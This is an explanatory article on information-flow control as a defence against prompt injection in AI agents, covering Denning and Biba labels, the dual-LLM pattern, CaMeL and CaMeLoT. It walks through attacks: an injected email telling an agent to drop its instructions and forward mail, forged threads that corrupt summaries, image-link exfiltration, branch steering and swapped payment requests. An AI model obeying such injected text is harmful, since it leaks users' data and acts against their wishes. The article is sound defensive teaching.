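# Information-flow control for keeping untrusted content out of what AI agents write and send

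## What can go wrong when an AI agent writes a draft from text that outsiders control?

Information-flow control is a computer security method in which a system attaches labels to data, passes those labels on to everything it derives from the data, and checks them before it acts. Researchers worked out the theory in the 1970s, largely for military and government computers. Since about 2024, researchers have been applying it to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, chooses actions on a user's behalf and other software carries them out.

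Agents now prepare emails, documents and code using material from inboxes, web pages and code repositories. Much of that material is untrusted content, meaning text or data that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. A draft is an action the agent has prepared, such as an email or a code change, that has not yet taken effect. Information-flow control limits how untrusted content can affect the draft.

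### How an agent reads and acts

An LLM only produces text. To let it act, developers give it tools, which are functions such as reading a mailbox or sending a message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the usual design, called the agent loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

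Software outside the model runs the tools and can block a call. But the model receives the history as one long string, with the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email one after another.

An LLM cannot reliably tell which parts of that string are instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read. The model then follows them as if the user had given them.

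The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. This defense does not work for prompt injection because natural language has no grammar that separates code from data, as a query language does, a point Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that someone with fewer privileges can persuade to misuse its powers.

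Phone networks once had a similar flaw, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could forge them by whistling, until a new system moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Some researchers are trying to build something like a separate channel into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different internal representations from the model's first layer onward. Models with this design score better on tests of separation, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will never treat data as instructions.

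Training models to resist injections, or filtering for them, has the same weakness. Narisetty and colleagues describe a test of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods to the defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Attackers can also keep trying, for example by sending more emails. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. In coding tasks, attacks against it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

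### Three harms

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. In one of those emails, an attacker tells the agent to drop its earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

If the injection works, the agent does something the user didn't ask for. Here it sends an extra email, but with other tools it could delete a file or make a payment.

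Private data can also leak, since the top email may be confidential. This is a separate problem from the unwanted action, because a leak can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by the team behind the Costa paper, describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent that has read both may put Priya's figures into a helpful reply to Marco.

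The remaining harm is a false summary. The agent reads the emails, writes the summary and sends it to the manager as the user asked, but the summary contains something the attacker made up. This is a text-only attack, an injection that changes a draft's content without changing which actions the agent takes.

There is a fair amount of recent evidence that summaries are easy to corrupt. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company Forcepoint hid instructions in the HTML of an email and altered a summariser's output every time. This was a laboratory test of a single summariser with no safeguards, by a company that sells protection, so it shows that the attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work on a commercial product. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*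 (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Permiso used text in an email to insert phishing-style alerts into summaries by Microsoft Copilot, which is a commercial product. Real attackers are also trying this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

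A follow-up by Forcepoint is more worrying for anyone who drafts from email. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports that Forcepoint researchers changed an AI summary by forging earlier messages in the email thread, without using hidden text or anything that looked like a command. According to a Japanese account by 三村 (2026), *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, the test covered six conditions and 60 runs, and false amounts and dates could reach the summary. Forcepoint calls this prompt injection, but the email contains false information and no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would not detect it.

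When an agent's job is to write, an injection can do harm simply by causing a bad sentence. Narisetty and colleagues, however, argue that when an agent with tools follows an injection, "the damage is not a bad sentence but an action". Most of the defences they review also focus on actions.

### Asking a person first

The usual remedy is a commit gate, where a person must approve a draft before it takes effect. In the Project X case, the user would see an email addressed to a stranger and might stop it. A false delivery date in the summary is much harder to spot, because the user would have to check the original emails.

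People also pay less attention to approval requests when nearly all of them are harmless. They get used to clicking yes, and the rare harmful request looks much like the rest. Costa and colleagues call this "confirmation fatigue". Microsoft adds that constant approval takes away the autonomy that made the agent useful.

### Label, propagate, check

Information-flow control moves part of the decision from the person to ordinary software. Microsoft divides the method into three steps, which look like this in the Project X case:

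1. Label. The mail tool marks the attacker's email as untrusted when the agent fetches it. The user's own request starts out as trusted.
2. Propagate. The agent writes a summary from all the emails, and the software marks the summary as untrusted too, because one of its sources was. The untrusted label that passes from a source to everything derived from it is known as taint.
3. Check. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a rule and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. This is a policy check.

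The check relies on labels, not on reading the email or guessing whether it looks suspicious, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. The check works only if the labels are correct from the start and the rule covers the harm in question.

The two kinds of label are integrity labels, which record whether data is trusted or who could have written it, and confidentiality labels, which record who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the software has to compute a label for the result, using an operation called a join.

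For confidentiality, the join is the overlap between the two sets of readers. Suppose that Ana is the user, Ben is her manager, and Carla and Dev are colleagues. One email about Project X is open to three people and another to a different three:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Carla, Dev} = {Ana, Carla}

Only two people may read a summary of both emails, and Ben is not one of them. Sending it to him would show him something from an email he was not meant to see, so the software should stop and ask Ana. If she agrees, she declassifies the summary, which means she deliberately releases it to someone its label does not cover. If Ben had also been allowed to read the second email, the overlap between the two emails' permitted readers would have included him, and the agent could have sent the summary without asking.

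For integrity, the join is the union of the two sets of possible writers. Suppose that Ana or Carla could have written one document, and Carla or an outsider could have written another:

{Ana, Carla} ∪ {Carla, outsider} = {Ana, Carla, outsider}

If three people between them could have shaped two sources, any of the three could have shaped a text that draws on both. Many systems track this more simply, with only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted. A summary of nine emails from colleagues and one from the attacker is therefore labeled untrusted, even though most of the emails are trusted.

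Labelling a text trusted or untrusted does not show whether it is true. Labels track influence on a decision, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what agents do, that a piece of data can influence a decision without being evidence for it.

### Denning's lattice and Biba's rule

The mathematics comes from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Her paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) starts with a set of security classes, a relation that defines which class may flow into which, and an operator that combines two classes. Under a few mild assumptions, these form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound. This bound, called the join, is the lowest class into which both may flow. In the reader example, fewer readers means a higher class, so the join shrinks the set of readers.

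Denning argues that any structure other than this one would be inconsistent. If a program may store a + b in a location c, it must also be allowed to store a there, since b could be zero. The structure is useful in practice because a chain of steps is secure if each step is. An agent can read fifty messages and keep one label for its whole history, updating it with a join after each message.

Denning's examples mostly concern secrets. Kenneth Biba took up the opposite problem, the corruption of good data by bad, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba gives every program and every file an integrity level. Under one of his policies, the low-water mark, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own:

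new level of program = min(level of program, level of file)

The program may then modify only files at or below its new level. Biba's minimum is equivalent to the join that Costa and colleagues use, because Biba puts trusted data at the top and they put untrusted data there. Narisetty and colleagues apply the rule to agents, so a model that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise an action that requires trust.

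The drawback, which Biba recognized immediately, is that a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by being restarted. The Project X agent locks itself out in a similar way. It starts out trusted but loses the right to send anything once it opens the attacker's email. This stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from sending the summary the user asked for.

Biba's other policies do not help much. His strict policy forbids a program to read anything below its own level, so an agent could not open mail from outsiders. His ring policy lets a program read anything but relies on the program to validate what it reads, which an LLM cannot be relied on to do. The main designs for agents, which are the dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES, are attempts to get around this problem, mostly by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

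### What a label can miss

These designs depend on a distinction between control flow and data flow. Control flow is the sequence of actions and the choices between them, such as reading the emails, summarising them and sending the summary to the manager. Data flow is the movement of content through those actions. In a plain agent loop, the attacker's email can influence which actions the agent takes, because the model reads it before choosing the next tool call. If the agent fixed its sequence of actions before opening any mail, the attacker's words could still end up in the summary, but they could not add a second email to the plan.

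A program can also leak data through its control flow. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies data or computes something from it, from implicit flows, in which someone can infer data from what the program did or did not do. For example, suppose b is nonzero and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0". The program never copies a into b, but anyone who looks at b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if the condition failed and the program did nothing.

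An agent can leak in the same way. Suppose Ana asks it to book a call with an outside supplier if the Project X emails mention a delay. The invitation contains no confidential text, and its label may be clean, but a supplier who knows about the arrangement can tell whether there is a delay by whether the invitation arrives. Each yes-or-no choice like this reveals one bit, so ten of them can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

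Costa and colleagues guarantee only that explicit flows respect the labels. They estimate that blocking implicit flows too would essentially require forbidding every tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read anything confidential. They consider that too restrictive and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, accept the same compromise.

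## How does the dual-LLM pattern keep untrusted text away from the model that acts?

Under Biba's low-water-mark rule, an agent can no longer send anything once it opens a stranger's email. In April 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed a way around this restriction in his post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He splits the agent into two models. One reads the stranger's email, and the other decides what to send without ever seeing the email's text.

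### Two models and a controller

The planning model, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and chooses which tools to call. It reads only trusted text, mainly what the user types. The quarantined model reads untrusted content, such as emails and web pages, and produces output such as a summary. It has no tools, and Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment".

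The controller sits between the two models and is ordinary software with no language model in it. It handles communication with the user, starts both models, runs the tools and stores all the untrusted text. The planning model refers to that text by a hidden variable, a name such as `$VAR1` that stands for the text. The planning model can choose where the variable goes, but it never receives the text itself.

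The two models can be copies of the same LLM, because what matters is that they have separate conversations. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, write the separation as two functions:

planning model's action = π_p(T, ∅, I)

quarantined model's output = π_q(T, U, I)

T is trusted text, U is untrusted text and I is the history of the conversation so far. Each model has its own T and I. The planning model has ∅, the empty set, where an ordinary agent would have U.

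### The Project X task, step by step

Willison's own example summarises one email and displays the result. The Project X task is slightly longer, because the summary has to go to Ben, the manager of the user, Ana:

1. Ana asks the agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to Ben. The controller passes her request to the planning model, which reads all of it.
2. The planning model requests a mailbox search for "Project X" and asks the controller to store the result as `$VAR1`.
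3. The controller runs the search and puts ten emails into `$VAR1`, including the attacker's. It tells the planning model only that the search has finished.
4. The planning model asks the controller to run the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarise the progress of this project: `$VAR1`".
5. The controller replaces `$VAR1` with the text of the ten emails and sends the prompt to the quarantined model. No model has read the attacker's words until now.
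6. The quarantined model returns some text. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the planning model that the summary is ready.
7. The planning model requests an email to Ben with `$VAR2` as its body.
8. The controller replaces `$VAR2` with the stored text. The draft is now complete, and the controller can send it or show it to Ana first.

The quarantined model may try to follow the attacker's instruction to send the top email to an outside address, but it can only write text. Even if it writes a valid request to the email tool, the controller stores the request as text in `$VAR2`, and Ben receives that text as his summary.

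### What may return to the planning model

The pattern depends on the controller never passing unfiltered output from the quarantined model to the planning model. A summary of an email that contains an injection may contain the injection too, because an injection can make a model repeat it, and passing the text through more models doesn't remove it.

Willison allows one exception, for output that software can verify as one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose Ana also wants Carla to get a copy if the emails mention a delay. The quarantined model can answer "delay" or "no delay", and the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those before passing it to the planning model. The attacker may still be able to change the answer, and so decide whether Carla gets a copy, but can't use it to give the planning model a new instruction.

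Some systems use the name "dual-LLM" without following the rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a defence in which the quarantined model summarises every tool result and the planning model reads the summary, so testing this defence does not test Willison's pattern. The prompt tells the quarantined model not to reproduce anything that looks like an instruction, but this is weak protection because an injection works by making a model disregard its prompt. Hu and colleagues tested a similar weakness in their own design, where one agent reads bug reports and sends short hints to another agent that acts. When they added text to the reports telling the reading agent to copy an attack into its hint, it did so every time.

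Strict formatting is not the same as a fixed set of categories either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest that a coding agent could read third-party documentation as a list of functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, wonders whether that is safe, since an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`. (`rm -rf` is a Unix command that deletes files without asking.)

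### What an attacker can still do

The pattern guarantees that untrusted text cannot choose the tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes this in a model of agents built for a proof assistant (software that checks proofs). An injection cannot add a tool call to the plan and can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, which the plan then uses.

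This holds even if the attacker dictates every word the quarantined model writes, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. Models have become much better at resisting injection since 2023. In *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, his running archive of notes, Willison discusses a test of Anthropic's coding agent that the company commissioned in July 2026. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models, with a separate classifier checking the agent's actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he would still rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

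The guarantee does not cover the text behind a hidden variable. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an attacker may have tampered with a draft even if the planning model handled it only as a symbol. The draft could contain a false delivery date for Ben, hidden confidential data, a request to the user's coworkers, or a new injection aimed at someone else's AI assistant.

Private data can leak without any unplanned tool call. In one of Dongol's examples, the quarantined model has to answer an attacker's email and can also see the user's private notes. The reply should draw only on the email, but after an injection the model quotes the notes, and the planned reply sends them to the attacker.

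The damage depends on what the controller puts into the quarantined model's prompt and where it sends the output. In the Project X task, the quarantined model can't leak an email that the search didn't return, and its output goes only to Ben. But if the agent has to look up Ben's address in an untrusted email, the attacker can substitute another address. Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw in his design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

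Just displaying the text can leak data too. If the summary contains an image whose web address encodes private data, Ana's computer sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image, without her clicking anything. Willison would therefore forbid any model that mixes untrusted content with private data from producing outbound links or images. In May 2026 he described a leak of this kind in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, a commercial agent that could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them.

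### Willison's own objections

Willison calls his proposal "pretty bad" and worries mainly about its complexity. With every new feature, programmers could mistakenly let untrusted text reach the planning model, and one such mistake undoes the protection. Even a small addition could do this, such as a search tool that reports "10 emails found" and includes the subject line of the latest one, which an attacker may have written.

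He also expects a worse user experience. The planning model can't read the material it works with, so it can't change its plan when an email contains something unexpected. How much this matters depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for most uses of an email assistant, because incoming mail should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. They based this on the nature of the tasks and did not measure it.

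Bug fixing is a much harder case, because the agent has to learn what to fix from the untrusted bug report. Hu and colleagues gave an agent 232 bug-fixing tasks with injections in the reports. Without a defence, the agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, but 97.0% of the attacks succeeded. When the researchers split the agent in two and allowed no communication back to the planning model, both figures fell to zero. This version was stricter than Willison's, which would have let the planning model learn the category of the bug.

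*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) widens Willison's exception to make such tasks possible. The quarantined model may return numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. For a bug report, it returns the type of bug, the numbers of the relevant files and the lines to look at. The design also limits the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message. On 180 bug-fixing tasks, no injection succeeded, and the agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% for an undefended agent. The design recovers much of the lost usefulness, but an attacker can still send the agent to the wrong file.

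Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object to building the dual-LLM split into an agent's architecture, because doing so fixes in advance where untrusted text is isolated. They designed a small programming language in which a program can copy a conversation, use the copy for one job and discard it. This lets a programmer separate trusted from untrusted text wherever a task needs it, while the language uses labels on the data to enforce the security rules.

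Willison's remaining objection is that an attacker can work through the user. The planning model trusts whatever Ana types, so if she pastes text from a web page into her request, it may read an attacker's instructions directly. An attacker can also trick her into sending out private data. The summary might contain her data encoded as random-looking characters, with an invitation to paste them into a website to see a funny picture. The controller can't prevent this, because Ana sends the data herself.

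### Map-reduce and the other patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list six patterns, including the dual-LLM pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

- **Action-selector:** the model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
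- **Map-reduce:** separate models each process one piece of untrusted data, and a further step combines their restricted answers.
- **Dual LLM:** the planning model handles untrusted data only through hidden variables or verified answers.
- **Code-then-execute:** the model writes its plan as a computer program, as in CaMeL.
- **Context-minimization:** the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, in case the prompt itself contains an injection.

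Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-LLM pattern. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In a plain agent, a malicious file could contain instructions for the model to read other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, the agent starts a separate quarantined model for each file in the "map" step, and each model outputs only whether its file contains an invoice. In the "reduce" step, the software collects the matching files and another model writes and sends the email. That model has tools, so it must work from the yes-or-no answers without reading the files.

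The most a malicious file can do now is get itself counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by submitting a fake one. It can't affect how the agent treats any other file. The Project X agent lacks this protection because one quarantined model reads all ten emails together, so the attacker's email can change the summary of the other nine. Ana could use map-reduce to count how many of the emails report a delay, and the attacker could then change the count by at most one. But she asked for a written summary, which needs details that yes-or-no answers can't supply.

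## How does CaMeL track where each value in an action came from?

The dual-LLM pattern stops an attacker from choosing which tools the agent uses, but not from choosing the values passed to them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which is designed to protect those values as well.

In the paper's example of the gap, which Willison reproduces, a user such as Ana asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that his email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A dual-LLM agent can plan this from her request alone, but its quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The agent would then send the document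 to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

### A program instead of a conversation

CaMeL keeps both models but replaces the controller with an interpreter, which is software that runs a program one step at a time. It handles a request like this:

1. Plan. The planning model reads Ana's request and writes a complete program for the task before the agent has opened anything.
2. Run. The interpreter works through the program and calls the tools. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
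3. Tag. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Check. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that looks at the capabilities of the values going into the tool.

The program is written in a restricted form of Python. According to Willison, DeepMind chose Python because LLMs already write it well. The restricted form excludes arbitrary `while` loops (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026), and a program can't define its own functions or use recursion (*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026). It can still contain simple loops and `if` statements, so untrusted data may decide which branch the agent takes, but the data can't add a step that the planning model didn't write.

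The planning model writes code for data it will never see, so it needs to know the data's format in advance. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and work out which part is the date. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of the output format to every tool they tested, and they report that DeepMind had to do the same. They consider this a small job that developers do once for each set of tools.

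The split also helps with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on Ana's own computer. As Willison explains, the company running the planning model would then see her request but none of her documents.

### Capabilities and policies

In older security work, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants its holder the right to use it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that in CaMeL it is only a tag. The policy checks this tag, which grants no rights by itself.

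Each value has two kinds of capability, which Nikolaou and colleagues call Sources and Readers. Sources serve as an integrity label and Readers as a confidentiality label. Anything directly from the user counts as trusted. A tool's output may be trusted or untrusted, and sometimes this depends on its content. In their example, a calendar event is private to the user and the people invited, and its description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

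A policy is a short Python function attached to a tool. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues show a policy for a tool that changes a bank password, which allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A new password that an attacker hid in a transaction description would fail this check, however convincing the description was. In Willison's example of a simple email task, the agent may always read the last email, but may send one without asking only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user to approve the message.

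### The Bob task, line by line

For Ana's request, the planning model might write this program:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose that Ana, Bob and Carla share the notes, and that an attacker has managed to add a line to them. The document is a price list, which Ana has shared only with Bob. After the first four lines, the interpreter holds these values:

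| Variable | Content | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | the notes, including the attacker's line | shared notes | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `title` | the name of the price list | shared notes, quarantined model | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `address` | the attacker's address | shared notes, quarantined model | Ana, Bob, Carla |
| `document` | the price list | Ana's files, shared notes, quarantined model | Ana, Bob |

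The document inherits the sources of `title` because the notes determined which file the agent fetched. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both the price list and the notes.

The first four lines only read things, so their policies allow them. The interpreter stops at the fifth line, before sending the email. Suppose the policy for sending email requires that the address come from a trusted source or be in Ana's contacts, and that its owner be one of the document's permitted readers. The attacker's address fails both requirements, so the software blocks the email or asks Ana.

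Small changes to the example show what this policy can and can't do:

- If the notes contain Bob's usual address, the email goes out without a question. The address has passed through untrusted text, but it matches one of Ana's contacts.
- If Bob has just changed his address and the notes contain the new one, the software stops the email. The new address has the same tags as the attacker's, and Ana has to find out for herself whether it is real.
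- If the attacker leaves the address alone and changes the title to that of a confidential salary review, the software stops the email because Bob isn't allowed to read the review.
- If the attacker changes the title to that of an old price list that Bob may read, the email goes out with the wrong attachment.

The wrong price list gets through because both conditions concern the recipient, and the recipient meets them. A stricter policy could also require the title to come from a trusted source. But Ana asked the agent to find the title in the notes, so that policy would make the software stop and ask her every time.

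### What DeepMind left out of scope

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's threat model (the list of what an attacker is assumed to control) treats the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of certain tools as trusted. Text that Ana pastes from a web page into her request therefore counts as hers, as it does in the dual-LLM pattern.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL also explicitly does not aim to prevent text-only attacks. CaMeL would tag the Project X summary as untrusted, but a policy about recipients would not stop a false date in it from reaching Ben. This is a large omission for an agent that mainly drafts text.

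According to Garby and colleagues, DeepMind also excluded from CaMeL's threat model a kind of attack on tasks where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. In one test from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks and attacks, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information-flow control in general, since the software would have to either judge whether the text looked suspicious or refuse every payment based on a file. I think they describe the limit fairly, but the attack still matters in practice because people do ask assistants to pay attached invoices.

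### The work of writing policies

Someone has to write a policy for every tool that can do harm, and decide who could have written the output of every tool that reads something. Even for AgentDojo's four small simulated environments (office work, banking, travel and Slack), CaMeL needed 28 policies for the tools that change something and tagging rules for another 46 that only read, going by Nikolaou and colleagues' counts.

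In a passage that Willison quotes, DeepMind's paper lists the need for users to write, specify and maintain policies as a limitation, along with the fatigue from too many approval requests. Willison is wary of any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions.

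Mistakes in the tags may be harder to notice than mistakes in the policies. If a developer marks the shared notes as trusted, every policy in the Bob task that checks trust will return the wrong result. Narisetty and colleagues argue that every defence of this kind depends on whoever assigns the first labels, and that researchers have said too little about how to assign them.

A company could have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a set of proposals from May 2025 by two authors at a security firm, expect this to produce duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest keeping the rules in a central library, with common ones such as "share only within the company" available for reuse. They would also tag anything that came from a file the user uploaded, and sort actions by risk:

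- **Green:** reading public or openly shared data needs only a basic check of where the data came from.
- **Yellow:** a change within the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if any of the values are untrusted.
- **Red:** an action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders needs the full capability checks and approval by multi-factor authentication.

Sorting actions by risk should mean fewer questions about harmless ones. It wouldn't help much with email, though, because Tallam and Miller put sending email in the red tier, so Ana would have to approve every message. Their other suggestions include screening the user's request for suspicious phrases and scanning the agent's output for hidden instructions. These filters would cover some of what CaMeL leaves out, but attackers can adapt to them. The proposals are mostly untested, and the paper's reference for CaMeL leads to a paper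 on a different subject, so I wouldn't rely much on its performance estimates.

### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL's policies work because a tool such as `send_email` has a clear meaning and a named parameter for the recipient. A computer-use agent has no such tools. It operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing, and it normally looks at a new screenshot before each action. A planning model that isn't allowed to see the screen would seem unable to do this.

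In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed that it can, if it plans for what might appear. Their planning model writes one long program with a branch for each situation it expects, following a pattern they call Observe-Verify-Act. Suppose a website may or may not show a cookie banner:

1. Observe. A quarantined vision model describes the screen.
2. Verify. A quarantined language model compares the description with a prediction in the program, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false.
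3. Act. The interpreter follows the branch for that answer, for instance by clicking at the position where the vision model found the "accept" button.

Computer-use plans are much longer than AgentDojo plans. An average AgentDojo plan has about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in 52 lines of code, while a computer-use plan has 41 tool calls and 40 branches in 213 lines. About half of a computer-use plan is fallback steps that never run. Foerster and colleagues note that people could inspect such a plan before it starts, which a step-by-step agent doesn't allow, but I doubt many users could usefully review 213 lines of code with 40 branches.

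The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. On 60 tasks, a small open-source agent solved 18% within three attempts with a basic version of CaMeL and 58% with Observe-Verify-Act. For a stronger agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of the undefended agent's performance if any of five attempts can succeed, and 28% with one attempt. These tests used models from 2025. The quality of the planning model made the most difference, so newer models would probably do better.

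The design guarantees that the agent takes only actions in the plan, but an attacker can still influence which of those it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. Cookie banners are so common that an attacker can guess the plan has a branch for them. The agent follows that branch, clicks on the advertisement, and ends up on the attacker's website.

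A policy can't easily prevent this, because `click(340, 212)` might accept cookies, delete a file or send an email, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers therefore left policies out, so their agent has CaMeL's protection for the plan but no equivalent of the recipient check in the Bob task. If it sent Bob's document by clicking through a webmail page, no rule would stop it from using the attacker's address.

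### Checking a plan before it runs

In the Bob task, CaMeL detects the problem at the last line of the program, after it has found the notes, used the quarantined model twice and fetched the document. But the program already shows before it runs that the address will come from the notes. CaMeLoT, a September 2026 extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to check the program before any tool runs.

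CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. The Bob program has a start, an end and a state for each of its five lines. CaMeLoT marks which variables will hold untrusted data, and a standard tool called a model checker compares every possible path with a set of rules. The rules are in temporal logic, which can express statements about the order of events. A rule for the Bob task would be:

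AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

"AG" means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires the recipient to be trusted whenever the program sends an email. The Bob program breaks this rule at its fifth line. The model checker returns the path that leads there, and CaMeLoT turns it into feedback for the planning model, which tries to write a program that follows the rule. The new program might look Bob up in Ana's contacts instead. The agent hasn't read any untrusted text yet, so the feedback can't contain an attacker's instructions.

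Temporal logic can also express rules that CaMeL's policies can't naturally handle, because each CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time. The paper's examples come from a company's security team. One rule requires human approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network, and another requires that every incident ticket is eventually resolved or passed on. A similar rule could require a commit gate before every outgoing email. CaMeLoT could confirm that the program included the approval step, but not that the person read the draft.

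Because CaMeLoT checks a program before it runs, it has less information to work with. It can't determine who will be allowed to read a document at run time, and it treats any value as untrusted unless it can establish otherwise. It would reject the Bob program even if the notes turned out to contain Bob's usual address. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards to cover what CaMeLoT can't check in advance.

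Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. They then ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the model's plan failed to complete the task under either system. In the other 75, the two systems made the same decision 59 times. Only CaMeL blocked the plan in nine tasks, and only CaMeLoT did in seven.

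In another test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for the security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows that temporal logic covers more kinds of rule, but it doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in practice.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes another way to check an agent's code before it runs. The agent writes programs in Scala, whose compiler can verify that code handling confidential data cannot print, save or send that data. This needs no special interpreter, and the agent can use the whole language, including defining its own functions.

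### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, with one agent delegating tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that such a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

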